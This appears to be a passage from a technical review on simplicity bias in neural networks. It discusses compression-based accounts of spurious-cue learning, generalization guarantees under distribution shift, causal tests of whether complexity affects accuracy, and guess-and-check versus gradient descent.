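Marty and colleagues tested these predictions on EMNIST, an extended version of MNIST with 280,000 digits. The task was to tell whether a digit was 5 or higher. They trained small fully connected networks on datasets of many sizes and used special test sets to find out which cue each network relied on.

In one experiment, a digit's shape always indicated the right answer, and its colour did so 75 percent of the time. Networks trained on few images relied on colour, and those trained on more relied on shape. More data therefore raised accuracy on images where colour was no longer informative.

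More data had the opposite effect when the spurious cue was complex. Red meant "5 or higher" in half of the images and "below 5" in the other half, so colour alone was useless. A watermark along the edge of each image showed which half the image belonged to, but a network had to memorize 100 patterns to read it. Marty and colleagues also flipped 15 percent of the labels, so shape matched the label only 85 percent of the time, while colour and watermark together always did. As the training set grew, the networks first relied more on shape, then switched to the watermark. Training on less data therefore kept them from relying on a cue that would fail on shifted data.

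Marty and colleagues then varied the reliability of the colour and shape cues and the number of watermark patterns. Networks gave up an unreliable cue sooner, and they needed more data to adopt the watermark when there were more patterns to memorize. The correlation between the predicted and observed dataset sizes at which networks switched cues was 0.976. This strongly supports the theory, but only for networks with two hidden layers on an artificial task. The networks changed cues gradually, whereas the theory predicts abrupt switches because it considers only rules that use separate sets of features.

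The theory also fits the main results on the MNIST-CIFAR collages. When the digit always predicts the label correctly, using the photograph saves no corrections, so a compressor never switches to it. If the digit is wrong in 1 percent of images, corrections take about 0.08 bits per image, or 4,000 bits over 50,000 images. Saving those bits could be enough to offset the longer description of a more complex rule, and Kirichenko and colleagues found that networks learned the photographs in this case.

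It is harder to explain why networks ignored the fully reliable banded coordinates in the artificial data of Shah and colleagues. The easy coordinate was uninformative for 10 percent of the points, so a rule based on it alone needs about 0.1 extra bits per example to encode the labels. But the result does not necessarily contradict the theory. If learning the bands took 5,000 examples at nearly 1 bit each, the banded rule would use about 5,000 bits during learning and would not give a shorter total encoding until there were about 50,000 examples.

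### A guarantee for shifted data

Ge and colleagues study rules that fit the training source equally well but give different answers elsewhere. They assume that when the data shift, only the mix of inputs changes, and the correct answer for each input stays the same. They also assume that the true parameters, β*, are the simplest of those that minimize the expected loss on the training source. A function R(β) measures complexity, such as the sum of the squared weights.

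Suppose the label equals the first input, x₁, in all the training data, and the second input, x₂, is always 0. Every rule of the form x₁ + b·x₂ fits perfectly. The sum of its squared weights is 1 + b², so the simplest rule by this measure has b = 0. That rule is correct if the true rule is x₁ but wrong if the true rule is x₁ + x₂, and no amount of data from this source would reveal the error.

Their estimator minimizes

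average loss on n training examples + λ × R(β),

which is ordinary weight decay when R is the sum of the squared weights. In the main theorem, every other rule that fits is more complex than the true one by at least a fixed gap, Δ. Ge and colleagues set

λ = (8B₀/Δ) × √(log n / n),

where B₀√(log n / n) limits how far the measured loss is likely to be from its true value. The penalty on any alternative is then larger than the penalty on the true rule by at least λΔ, which is eight times this limit. Sampling error is therefore very unlikely to make an alternative look better. As n grows, λ shrinks, so the penalty distorts the true parameters less and less.

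With enough data, the estimator's loss on shifted data exceeds that of the true rule by at most

(a + b/Δ²) × log n / n,

with high probability. The constant a is small when the training data pin down the parameters that matter on the shifted data, and b reflects how strongly the penalty distorts those parameters. Doubling the data roughly halves the bound, while halving the gap quadruples its second term. In a second theorem, alternatives can be almost as simple as the true rule, provided that their parameters are also very close to the true ones. The bound then shrinks a little more slowly, at a rate of about 1/n^0.93 in the slowest case the theorem covers.

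The theorems don't apply directly to neural networks. They assume that the model has few parameters relative to the data and that no two sets of parameters are equally simple and fit equally well. Neural networks violate the second assumption, because swapping two hidden units changes the parameters but not the function or the size of the weights. Ge and colleagues discuss a similar problem in a simpler model and suggest treating equivalent parameters as one, but leave the proof to future work.

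### Circles and cubes

Ge and colleagues first support their assumption with a diffusion model that draws circles. The circles vary in size, colour and background, with two options for each, giving eight combinations. They trained the model on 200,000 images of four of the eight combinations, and it also drew the other four correctly.

They then built a simpler version in which a small network had to copy three numbers from its input to its output. The training points lay near four corners of a cube with sides of length 1. The network also worked near the other four corners, though less precisely, with a typical error of about 0.12 per number at the worst one. For comparison, they trained other networks to copy correctly near the first four corners and give wrong answers near the rest. These networks consistently had larger weights.

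This result supports the assumption for a target that is simple by design. Copying is a single linear rule, while most of the alternatives had to follow different rules in different parts of the cube, so their larger weights are not surprising. The experiments also used ordinary training, without the penalty in the theorems, so they do not test the theorems' guarantee.

### When the simplest rule is spurious

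A small change to the linear example makes the assumption fail. Suppose that the true label equals a shape score s, and that a colour score c always equals 2s in the training data. Any rule w₁s + w₂c with w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 then fits perfectly. The true rule has weights of 1 and 0, whose squares sum to 1. Weights of 0.2 and 0.4 also fit, and their squares sum to 0.2, so the penalty selects this rule instead. If the data then shift so that c = −2s, the selected rule predicts 0.2s − 0.8s = −0.6s, which has the wrong sign. More training data would bring the estimator closer to this wrong rule.

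The collages are a similar case if the vehicle determines the label after the shift, since the digit is the simpler cue. The network described earlier, which was trained with a penalty on complexity, relied entirely on the digits.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, found the same problem in transformers that work through nested arithmetic step by step. Some could read all the previous working, and others only the subproblem they were solving. In six experiments, the researchers planted a cue elsewhere in the working, and this cue matched the answer during training.

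| Transformer reads | Accuracy on familiar data (%) | Accuracy after the cue stops matching (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All the working | 99.7–100 | 0.3–14.7 |
| Only the current subproblem | 90.3–100 | 86.0–99.7 |

After the shift, the transformers that could read everything gave the answer suggested by the cue in 70 to 99 percent of cases. Yang and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias, although they did not measure the length of the rules the transformers learned.

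They also prove that a sufficiently short rule must be a shortcut. Suppose a rule that reads all the working fits the training data and is shorter than any fitting rule that reads only the current subproblem. Its answers must then depend on the irrelevant working, because otherwise the same rule could give the same answers from the subproblem alone, contradicting the assumption that every such rule is longer.

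The error bound described earlier for a learner with a complexity limit explains why the shortcut still looks good on familiar data. Yang and colleagues restate that bound in terms of a rule's length in bits. With 10,000 examples and 99 percent confidence, a rule that fits the examples perfectly has an error rate of at most 0.7 percent if it is 100 bits long and at most 7 percent if it is 1,000 bits long. If the shortcut is the shorter rule, it has the better guarantee on familiar data, but the bound doesn't cover shifted data.

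### Predictions for a complexity-raising intervention

Both accounts balance fit against complexity and favour the simpler of two rules that fit equally well. They differ on whether a spurious rule can fit the training source better than the right one. Marty and colleagues allow for this, as with the watermark, while Ge and colleagues assume it cannot happen. The table shows what each account implies for a choice between the right rule and a shortcut. The last column assumes that the intervention makes the more complex rule easier to learn.

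| Situation in training | Rule that compression favours | Does Ge and colleagues' assumption hold? | Effect of the intervention on shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut is simpler but fits worse | Shortcut, then the right rule as data grow | Yes | Helps at some dataset sizes |
| Shortcut is more complex but fits better | Right rule, then the shortcut as data grow | No | Hurts at some dataset sizes |
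| Both fit equally well, right rule is simpler | Right rule | Yes | Can hurt |
| Both fit equally well, shortcut is simpler | Shortcut | No | Can help |

In the worked example, an intervention that halved the length of every description would lower the switching point from 2,250 to 1,125 examples. The choice between the two rules would change only for datasets between those sizes. Marty and colleagues did not try such an intervention, but it would be a good test of their theory. In practice, it would also make many useless complex rules easier to learn, so accuracy could fall on both familiar and shifted data.

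Ge and colleagues' theory implies that a network with a weaker preference for simplicity loses its protection against solutions that fail on shifted data. The theory predicts little change on familiar data, because all the candidate solutions fit the training source equally well. It therefore does not explain why larger initial weights made tanh networks less accurate on familiar data.

*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) replaces the assumption that the simplest rule is right with a condition on the data. It studies sparse rules, which use only a few of the available features. It proves that a sparse rule that fits enough training data also works on shifted data if the features that it and the true rule use have the same joint distribution in both. All other features can change in any way. The collages violate this condition because the relationship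 between the digit and the photograph changes.

An experiment with census data illustrates the idea. A linear model was trained on people in California to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then tested on people in Texas. The experiment varied a penalty that controls how many of the 711 columns of data the model uses.

| Columns used | Accuracy in California (%) | Accuracy in Texas (%) |
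|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5 | 81.7 |
| 102 | 87.5 | 86.8 |
| 311 | 87.7 | 86.5 |
| 702 | 87.6 | 77.3 |

Going from 8 to 102 columns improved accuracy in both states. Using nearly all the columns made no difference in California but lowered accuracy in Texas by more than nine points. The denser models used columns whose values differed more between the states. Some of the drop in Texas may come from how Aaronson and colleagues prepared the data, since categories that occur only in California became columns of zeros for Texas.

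## Do these experiments show that simplicity causes good generalization?

These theories assume that a network's preference for simple functions affects its accuracy. The experiments support that assumption only if the interventions changed accuracy by changing complexity, and not in some other way.

### What a causal claim needs

Two things can be correlated because a third causes both, which statisticians call confounding. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) gives the example that people who ride in ambulances die more often than other people, possibly because serious injuries lead to both the ride and the death.

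Studies that only measure networks, such as most of those on input sensitivity, are open to confounding, which experiments largely avoid. If researchers change only the initial weights, making them larger, and accuracy falls, the larger weights caused the fall. But larger weights affect a network in several ways, and greater complexity may not be the effect that lowers accuracy.

Complexity becomes the more likely explanation if an experiment meets these conditions:

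- The intervention changes complexity and little else.
- Larger changes in complexity have larger effects. If the target has an ideal level of complexity, accuracy falls on either side of it.
- Raising complexity and lowering it have opposite effects.
- Different measures agree about which networks are more complex.

Suppose that networks become less accurate after a researcher replaces ReLU with another activation function. At least four explanations are possible:

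- The networks learn more complex functions, which give more wrong answers on new examples.
- The gradients become erratic or very small, so training settles on a worse solution.
- The outputs become larger, which makes the networks overconfident and changes how training corrects their errors.
- Different features become easier to learn, and they are less useful for the task.

Complexity could rise in all four cases, but it causes the drop in accuracy only in the first.

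Training problems can lower a network's test accuracy even when it fits its training data perfectly. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) trained sets of 2,000 small convolutional networks to tell the digits 0 and 7 apart, using only 16 images. Every network classified the 16 images correctly. Average test accuracy was 96.3 percent with standard initial weights and 83.6 percent with much larger ones.

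Because these were ReLU networks, the larger weights did not change the prior over functions, but they did produce large outputs. As a result, once a network classified every image correctly, its loss was so low that training almost stopped, leaving the boundary between the classes close to the training images. The networks lost almost 13 points of accuracy even though their initial simplicity bias had not changed.

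### How the experiments compare

| Intervention | Changes little besides complexity? | Effect follows the dose? | Both directions? | Measures agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger initial weights (Mingard and colleagues) | Largely on Boolean functions, doubtful on images | Yes, on images | No | Mostly |
| Prefactors on modular addition (*Neural Redshift*) | No, also affects training steps | Yes, with a peak | Yes | Yes, before training |
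| Learned activation functions (Teney and colleagues) | No | Depends on the dataset | Searched only for gains | Mostly |
| Smoothed CLIP models (Chang and colleagues) | Unclear | Yes on CIFAR-10, with a peak | Barely | No |
| Penalty on effective degree (Zhang and colleagues) | No, adds blended images | Unclear | No | No |
| Ensembles trained to disagree (Abe and colleagues) | No, directly alters good predictions | Roughly | Yes | Not measured |

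None of these experiments meets all the conditions. The work on Boolean functions comes closest to isolating complexity, but Mingard and colleagues could not make the bias toward simplicity much stronger. The modular addition experiment both raised and lowered complexity, but its prefactors also changed how sensitive the outputs were to each training step. The two experiments together are more convincing than either alone.

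### Could poor training produce the same pattern?

The strongest evidence that simplicity causes good generalization is that weakening the bias toward simple functions reduced the Boolean networks' accuracy less as the target became more complex. If a preference for simple functions helps, its benefit should disappear when the target is not simple, and it did. If the accuracy loss were instead a side effect of large weights, it would presumably have appeared on every target.

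Unfortunately, a side effect that does equal harm on every target can also look smaller on hard ones. A network that knows nothing about a yes/no target still gets about half the answers right, so there is a limit to how much worse it can get. Suppose that poor training makes a network guess at random on half of the unseen inputs:

| Error of a well-trained network (%) | Error with guessing on half the inputs (%) | Difference (points) |
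|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27.5 | 22.5 |
| 25 | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| 45 | 47.5 | 2.5 |

The shrinking gap is therefore consistent with both explanations. The results on modular addition are harder to explain by poor training, because the gap reversed and networks with the weaker bias did better on complex targets. Gaussian networks needed larger prefactors for targets that varied faster. If large prefactors only made training worse, small ones would have been best on every target.

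Poor training also cannot explain why the strongly biased networks did worse than chance on five-input parity. A network that had learned nothing useful would get about half of the unseen answers right. A network that gets most of them wrong must favour functions that disagree with the target.

Several details of the Boolean experiments are also evidence against training problems as the cause of the accuracy losses. Mingard and colleagues predicted the learned functions fairly well without any information about gradient descent, and their ReLU controls, trained with the same loss, did well at every weight spread. Mingard and colleagues also recorded each function as soon as the network classified all its training examples correctly, so neither group of networks could benefit from the later training that improved Peleg and Hein's well-initialized networks.

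The evidence on images is much weaker, because lazy training may have caused some of the losses there.

### Equal complexity but different accuracy

In Teney and colleagues' house-number experiments, equally complex networks differed in accuracy, so complexity alone does not determine accuracy. The researchers conclude that complexity is only one dimension of a network's inductive bias, and they list finding the others as an open problem.

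Complexity alone cannot determine accuracy. A function that returns its last input and a function that returns the opposite have the same Lempel-Ziv complexity, but one is right exactly when the other is wrong. The training data can rule out the wrong one, and a simplicity bias then helps choose among the functions that remain.

Mingard and colleagues reply more broadly by separating the question of why networks with far more weights than training examples generalize at all from the question of how to improve a network that already generalizes reasonably well. They propose simplicity bias as part of the answer to the first question and expect many other biases to matter for the second. They also say that gradient descent may add useful biases of its own.

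This reply is reasonable, but it narrows the claim. Most of the experiments on modern image models compare networks that already work well, so they address the second question. A one-point gain from smoothing CLIP does little to explain why CLIP generalizes at all. The Boolean experiments address the first question, but they do not show how much accuracy a modern network would gain or lose from a small change in complexity.

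### Measures that disagree

In *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, Zhang and colleagues tracked several measures while a network trained on 30 percent of the possible examples grokked modular division. Effective degree rose during memorization, peaked around the time the validation loss dropped, and then fell. The weight norm rose throughout, while the sharpness measures either fell early or fluctuated. The final solution was therefore simpler than the memorized one by effective degree but not by weight norm.

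This disagreement is not a serious problem for the simplicity explanation, because sharpness and the weight norm depend on the weights and not only on the function they compute. Disagreements between measures of the function itself matter more. Smoothing CLIP changed one such measure but hardly affected total variation. On CIFAR-10, a penalty on effective degree helped, but a Jacobian penalty did not.

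The choice of measure can also make the argument circular. Zhang and colleagues tried different ways to weight the polynomial coefficients, including squaring them, and kept the one that performed best. This is a sensible way to design a regularizer, but if researchers select a measure because it predicts or improves accuracy, its success is weaker evidence that simplicity in general does so.

Differences in training can also create misleading correlations. When Zhang and colleagues compared fine-tuned CLIP models, they analysed those trained with mixup separately from the rest. Mixup shifts both the generalization gap and the scale of the complexity measures, so pooling the models could have produced a correlation even if complexity had no effect on the gap.

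### The no-free-lunch theorems and real data

The no-free-lunch theorems show that all learners do equally well on average when every possible problem counts equally, so a simplicity bias gives no advantage on that average. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), by Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, argues that the bias can still help in practice, because most of the problems in that average are unlike any that people want to solve.

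Almost all possible sets of labels have no pattern. If one draws a string of binary digits at random, the chance that some program at least 11 digits shorter can produce it is at most 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. Goldblum and colleagues prove that learning is impossible on such labels. For n randomly labelled examples from C classes, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier p has an average loss of at least

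ln C − (ln 2 / n) × [K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log(1/δ) + c],

where K(p) is the length in bits of the shortest description of the classifier and c is a small constant. With two classes, guessing gives a loss of 0.69. With 10,000 random labels, a classifier that takes 1,000 bits to describe can lower the loss only to about 0.62, and it does that by memorizing some of the labels.

Goldblum and colleagues encoded the real labels of several datasets by storing a compressed network and corrections for its errors. For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and most of the tabular datasets they tried, this took far less space than random labels would need.

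They also found that one kind of network can suit very different data. They rearranged tables of advertising clicks and flight delays into images and trained convolutional networks on them, although neighbouring "pixels" had no spatial relationship. The networks still compressed well enough for a mathematical guarantee to account for most of their accuracy. The guarantee has the form

test error ≤ training error + √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

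With 50,000 examples and 99 percent confidence, the second term is about 8 percentage points if K is 1,000 bits and 26 if K is 10,000 bits.

Language models showed a similar bias. GPT-3, from 2020, assigned exponentially higher probabilities to number sequences that short formulas could generate, and this bias was stronger in larger versions.

Goldblum and colleagues therefore have a good answer to the claim that no bias can be widely useful. Real problems share enough structure for one bias to help on many of them. But this does not show that the bias helps because it favors simplicity. The guarantee, like the bound for a learner with a complexity limit, would hold equally for irregular functions if they were assigned short descriptions in advance. Shared structure also does not mean that simpler is always better. Teney and colleagues accept that a simplicity bias is very effective on average,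 but their tabular and algorithmic tasks are exceptions.

### Bennett's confounding argument

Bennett rejects the causal claim, writing that "complexity has no causal influence on generalisation". In Bennett's theory, a learner expresses a rule as a list of basic facts. The rule is simple if the list is short, and weak if it leaves many possibilities open. Bennett measures weakness by counting the list itself and all the longer lists that contain it.

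Suppose the only basic facts are "red" and "round". The rule "red" is compatible with two lists, "red" and "red and round", while the rule "red and round" is compatible only with itself. So the first rule is simpler and weaker.

Bennett had proved that choosing the weakest rule that fits is the best way to learn from few examples, assuming that all tasks are equally likely. In experiments, choosing weak rules instead of simple ones improved the rate of successful generalization by 110 to 500 percent. Bennett concludes that weakness, not simplicity, causes good generalization, and that weak rules are often simple because useful vocabularies tend to give them short descriptions. With an unlimited vocabulary, a single basic fact could express any rule, so all rules would be equally simple.

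The proof of this last point has a gap. It treats "red" and "round" as equivalent to a single new fact that means "red and round". But under Bennett's definition, equivalent rules must be contained in exactly the same lists, and the list "red, round" does not contain the new fact.

The theory is also hard to apply to these experiments. Its assumption that all tasks are equally likely resembles the one that Goldblum and colleagues reject as unrealistic. And a trained classifier gives an answer for every input, so it is unclear in what sense a simple function leaves more possibilities open than a complex one.

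However, Bennett is right that a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, and this matters for neural networks. Suppose someone shuffles the 128 possible inputs of the Boolean problem once, so that a network always receives 0110100, for example, when the real input is 1011001. The network and its training are unchanged, but the functions it favours now look complex when their outputs are listed in the original order.

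This network would do badly on most simple targets. But if someone shuffled a simple target in the same way, the network would learn it exactly as well as an ordinary network learns the original. A network that prefers complex-looking functions can therefore generalize very well if the target looks complex in the same way. Networks generalize better when the functions they favour match the target. Simplicity matters because ordinary networks favour functions that are simple by common measures, and many real targets are simple by those measures too.

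### Generalization without gradient descent

If randomly drawn networks generalize well whenever they fit the training data, good generalization cannot depend entirely on gradient descent. Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested this in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023) with guess-and-check, which draws random weights until a network classifies every training example correctly. On small training sets, these networks were about as accurate on new examples as networks trained with stochastic gradient descent. A search method that changes the weights without calculating gradients did about as well.

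Chiang and colleagues explain this with the volume hypothesis. Among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well occupy much more space than those that don't, so even a random search usually finds a good one.

Peleg and Hein showed that the close match between guess-and-check and gradient descent depended on poor initialization. In their experiment with the digits 0 and 7, guess-and-check reached 82.8 percent accuracy, almost the same as gradient descent with very large initial weights but far below gradient descent with standard ones. When they started gradient descent from networks that guess-and-check had found, accuracy almost always improved, so gradient descent does more than find a typical solution.

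#### The effect of depth and width

Guess-and-check also lets researchers vary an architecture without affecting how well it trains. Peleg and Hein found that deeper networks were less likely to fit the training data by chance, and were less accurate on new examples when they did fit it. They take the lower chance of fitting as a sign that deeper networks produce more complex functions. If so, greater complexity lowered accuracy in networks that were not trained by gradient descent. But they did not measure the functions' complexity directly, and their training sets had at most 32 images.

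*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that depth can have the opposite effect. The paper studies a simple model that multiplies several matrices together to reconstruct a table of numbers from partial measurements. The table has low rank, meaning all its rows are combinations of a few basic rows.

If a model is linear and its overall scale stays fixed, guess-and-check improves with depth until it is perfect. This may also be an effect of simplicity, since the product of many random matrices is close to rank one. As a model becomes wider, guess-and-check gets worse until it is no better than drawing the weights once and ignoring the data. Gradient descent did well at every width and depth in the experiments, so in wide models it supplies a bias that the architecture lacks.

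#### The effect of more data

Guess-and-check is impractical with hundreds of images because random weights almost never fit them all. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* instead uses a method from physics, a random walk through the possible weight settings. The walk is penalized for returning to combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often, and the strength of the penalty for each combination shows how common that combination is. The longest run took 645 hours.

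The table gives the results for the smallest of three networks, whose weights could only be +1 or −1. "Random" is the most common test accuracy among all the weight settings that fit the training data.

| Training images | MNIST, random (%) | MNIST, gradient descent (%) | Fashion-MNIST, random (%) | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
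| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

The advantage of gradient descent on MNIST fell from 30.2 to 13.5 percentage points as the training set grew. According to the study, this decline reconciles Peleg and Hein's results with those of Yang, Zhang and colleagues, who used larger training sets and found that typical solutions were often as good as those from gradient descent. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) gives a compatible explanation, that adding data changes which solutions occupy the most space.

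The trend is less clear in the error rates. On MNIST, random solutions made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The results do not yet show that the benefit of gradient descent disappears with enough data.

Still, a random solution that fits 600 MNIST images gets 75 percent of new ones right, while guessing would get only 10 percent. Much of the network's ability to generalize must therefore come from its architecture and the range of its weights.

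#### Why simple targets are easier to guess

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* also summarizes an argument that connects guess-and-check to simplicity. If random weights compute the target function with probability p, guess-and-check needs at most about 1/p draws on average, because the target always fits the training data. The method is then similar to choosing from a list of 1/p functions. By the bound for finite lists given earlier, its error with m training examples is roughly at most

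[ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)] / m.

With 100 examples and 99 percent confidence, this is about 18 percent if p is one in a million and 32 percent if p is one in a trillion.

The formula does not include complexity, so a simplicity bias helps only by making simple targets more probable. This agrees with the example of the shuffled inputs. The study therefore presents the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias. Good solutions occupy a large volume when the target is one of the simple functions the network favours.

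### Experiments that could separate the explanations

One useful experiment would apply guess-and-check to the tanh networks that Mingard and colleagues trained on Boolean functions. Researchers would draw weights with spreads of 1 and 8, keep the networks that fit a small training set, and compare the two groups' accuracy on the other inputs. Any difference would have to come from the prior, since the networks aren't trained.

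This looks feasible. An unbiased learner would fit 16 yes/no labels about once in 2¹⁶ = 65,536 draws, so finding 1,000 solutions would take about 66 million draws. Mingard and colleagues used more than that to estimate their priors. Simple targets would probably need fewer draws, at least with a spread of 1.

A second experiment would compare networks that reach the same complexity in different ways. Some could start with larger weights, some could use a larger prefactor, and some could train with a weaker complexity penalty. If only complexity matters, the networks should be about equally accurate. If accuracy depends on how they became complex, something else must be contributing, such as the features they learned or the size of their outputs.

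Researchers would have to match the networks' complexity carefully. In one of the Boolean experiments, the functions found with spreads of 1 and 8 did not overlap in complexity, so the comparison would need intermediate spreads. Picking out the few networks with a large spread that happened to learn simple functions would also be misleading, because they might be unusual in other ways. It would be better to adjust the interventions until all of them produce networks with the same average complexity, and to choose the measures of complexity before looking at accuracy.

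The reverse comparison would use networks that differ in complexity but train equally well, with similar training speeds, output sizes and margins. The explanations make different predictions:

| Comparison | If complexity is responsible | If training problems are responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Guess-and-check with small and large weight spreads | Accuracy differs | Accuracy is the same |
| Equal complexity reached in different ways | Accuracy is the same | Accuracy differs |
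| Different complexity, equally good training | Accuracy differs | Accuracy is the same |

Each comparison should include both simple and complex targets, because a network that favours complex functions should do better on some complex targets. Researchers could also run the last two comparisons on the MNIST-CIFAR collages to test shifted data and see whether equally complex networks rely equally on the photographs when the digits stop predicting the label.
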